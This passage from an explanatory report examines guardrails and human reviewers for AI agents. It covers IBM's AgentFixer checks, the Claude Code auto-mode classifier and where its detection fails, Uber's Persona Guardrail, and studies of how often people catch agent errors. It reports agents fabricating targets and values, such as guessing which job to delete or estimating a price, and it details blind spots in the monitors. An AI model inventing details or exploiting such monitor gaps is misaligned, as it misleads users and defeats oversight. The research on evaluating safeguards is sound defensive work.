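In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) applied fifteen checks to CUGA, an IBM agent for business use. A few are rules, including one that uses approximate matching to find details that the agent changed or made up. The rest are LLM judges that look for contradictions, missing instructions and format errors. The published results come from 24 benchmark tasks rather than customers' work, although IBM describes the tools as deployed. Three models ran the tasks, and the analysis covered 1,865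 of the 1,940 model calls.

Mulian and colleagues report detection rates of 64% to 88%, and add that many of the flagged problems did no harm. They didn't label the flags as right or wrong, so the tools have no measured precision or recall. Some of the checks examine an agent's standing instructions, which presumably change little between calls, so one missing instruction could produce a flag on every call.

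A guardrail that blocked calls this often would make the agent unusable, but the flags may still help developers. The IBM team used them to rewrite CUGA's instructions and tested the result on 204 web tasks. GPT-4o solved ten tasks it had previously failed and lost one. Llama 4 gained twelve and lost four, and Mistral Medium gained eight and lost two. The paper emphasises the smaller models, but only GPT-4o's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. The team also did not compare these results with those from instructions that engineers rewrote without the tools.

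### Vendors' production rates

The most detailed vendor figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a classifier, rather than the user, approves risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, this time generating reasoning before its output.

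| Anthropic's own figures | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is presumably nine of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

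Anthropic doesn't publish the share of actions that are dangerous. With these figures, most blocks would be correct only if that share were more than about one in 200.

The classifier covers targets that the agent guessed. In one case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier is designed to block this because the user never specified that job. However, it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls so that hostile text in them can't influence the verdict, and acknowledges that the classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up a job ID or fabricated it. If such a classifier checked Priya's email, it would receive her request for "the client team" but not her contact list, so it would have no good way to distinguish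 Elena from Sofia.

The rates also change with the inputs. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that used tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, and varied how clearly the user specified the target. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 sound ones (19.8%). The published rates imply that 51 of the misses never reached the classifier, presumably because auto mode allows some kinds of action, such as editing project files, without consulting it. The classifier missed 70% of the unsound actions that did reach it. An LLM judge supplied the labels, with some human checking. The 81% isn't a production rate either, but it suggests that Anthropic's 17% shouldn't be applied to ambiguous requests.

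*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's check on whether requests and replies stay within an agent's intended job. The check doesn't inspect tool calls or look for invented values. The paper reports that in production the check wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2%, but gives no counts for these rates. On the paper's own benchmark, the rates were 3.6% and 4.7%. The guardrail also rejects prompts above a length limit before the model reads them, which affected 2.1% of the production prompts counted. If most of those prompts were legitimate, the system turned away more than 1% of legitimate traffic, so the published rate of wrongful blocks probably excludes them.

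How often a guardrail intervenes does not show how often it is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that rate if the classifier blocked 0.4% of sound calls, independently of each other, and each session had 26 such calls.

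### How often people notice

Guardrails often pass doubtful actions to a person for confirmation, but people miss some errors too. Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice a wrong recipient in an agent's email, but there are measurements for similar mistakes.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to address the errors adequately. Like Priya, the doctors were checking messages drafted for them to send.

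Anthropic ran the largest test and has an interest in the result because it sells the alternative to human approval, an automated classifier. It paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Only six of the commands that testers refused got past the classifier, so using both would have caught 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

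The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The experiment also planted only dangerous commands, so it did not measure a false-positive rate for people or the classifier. A reviewer can recognize a destructive command from the command alone, but would have to remember what Priya asked for to notice that Dana's address is wrong.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 2% of an agent's actions were faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%.

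People catch more mistakes when they are asked to look for them, but they still miss too many. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people judge a web agent's answers using three different summaries of its work. Depending on the summary, they correctly assessed 9, 12 or 15 of 23 wrong answers, and misjudged at most two of 12 correct ones. They typically spent five to nine minutes on each answer, far longer than most people would spend before clicking an approval button. In an earlier part of the research, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth price in six runs and estimated one, which three of the six participants noticed.

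The final interface, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but had little effect on accuracy. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent. They resolved 28 of 71 defects that the visible tests didn't reveal. Where they failed, 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 defects in tasks that came right after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single good result may be enough to make people less careful, though the numbers are small and the tasks differed.

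*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an encouraging case. An audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One invention is too few to establish a rate, and doctors who know what treatment a patient received have an advantage over someone approving an unfamiliar command.

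Suppose 2% of Priya's emails have a wrong recipient. If she notices 65% of these errors, as people did with the best summary in the web study, 0.7% of the emails she approves will be wrong. If she notices 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, 1.7% will be wrong.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guardrail that sends every action to reviewers can be less safe than one that sends only some, because reviewers tire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do; some reports were in both groups. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that when users were asked to check only once, at the end, they had to go back through the agent's whole history to locate a mistake.

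Priya's confirmation request should therefore probably read "Dana Okafor, Outside lawyers, is not in the client team" instead of listing four addresses above an approval button. Her firm would have to test whether that wording would raise her catch rate.

### Rolling out a check

Before seeing any results, a team should decide what a detector must achieve to be allowed to block calls. Wu's example suggests including a minimum recall, so that a detector can't qualify just by flagging nothing. The team also needs limits on how many correct calls the detector may block and how many flags reviewers must handle each day.

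The check then runs in shadow mode. Pal and colleagues describe a good way to label the results. A stronger model judges real interactions without seeing the guardrail's verdict, and people review the cases where it disagrees with the guardrail, plus a sample where they agree. Without that sample, nobody would review inventions that both models accept. Pal and colleagues also keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those used to test it.

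To estimate recall, the team has to label calls that passed. Let $N_f$ and $N_p$ be the numbers of flagged and passed calls, and $a$ and $b$ the shares of each that turn out to be invented in random samples. Then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{aN_f}{aN_f + bN_p}$$

In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, the detector flagged 1,754 and passed 98,246. If the team labels a sample of flags and finds that 44% are right, then labels 1,000 passed calls and finds 12 inventions, it can estimate that the detector caught about 772 inventions and missed about 1,179, for a recall of 40%. Chance in the sample of passed calls alone means the recall could be anywhere from 27% to 53%. If the team had labelled 100 passed calls and found no inventions, the range would be 21% to 100%.

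Measuring the false-positive rate takes much less labeling than measuring the miss rate. Nearly all calls are sound, so dividing the number of false flags by the total number of calls gives a close estimate, and the team only has to label the flagged calls. This may be why vendors publish low false-positive rates based on thousands of calls, but miss rates based on a few dozen cases or no miss rates at all.

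At least two people should label part of each sample independently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who rated the risk of 125 agent actions reached a kappa of only 0.52. Where labelers disagree about what counts as invented, the team should clarify the definition before trying to improve the detector.

Shadow mode can't show how the agent reacts to a block. If the check meets the criteria, the team should first turn on blocking for a small share of traffic and measure the false-positive rate again, how many tasks the agent completes, and what it does when it retries. After the full launch, the team should keep sampling passed calls, because new clients, tools and models can change both error rates.

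The people who confirm an agent's actions need testing too. Priya's firm could occasionally show her a draft with a planted wrong recipient, which the software would not send even if she approved it. After a few months, the share of these drafts she had approved would be her miss rate on the firm's own kind of email.
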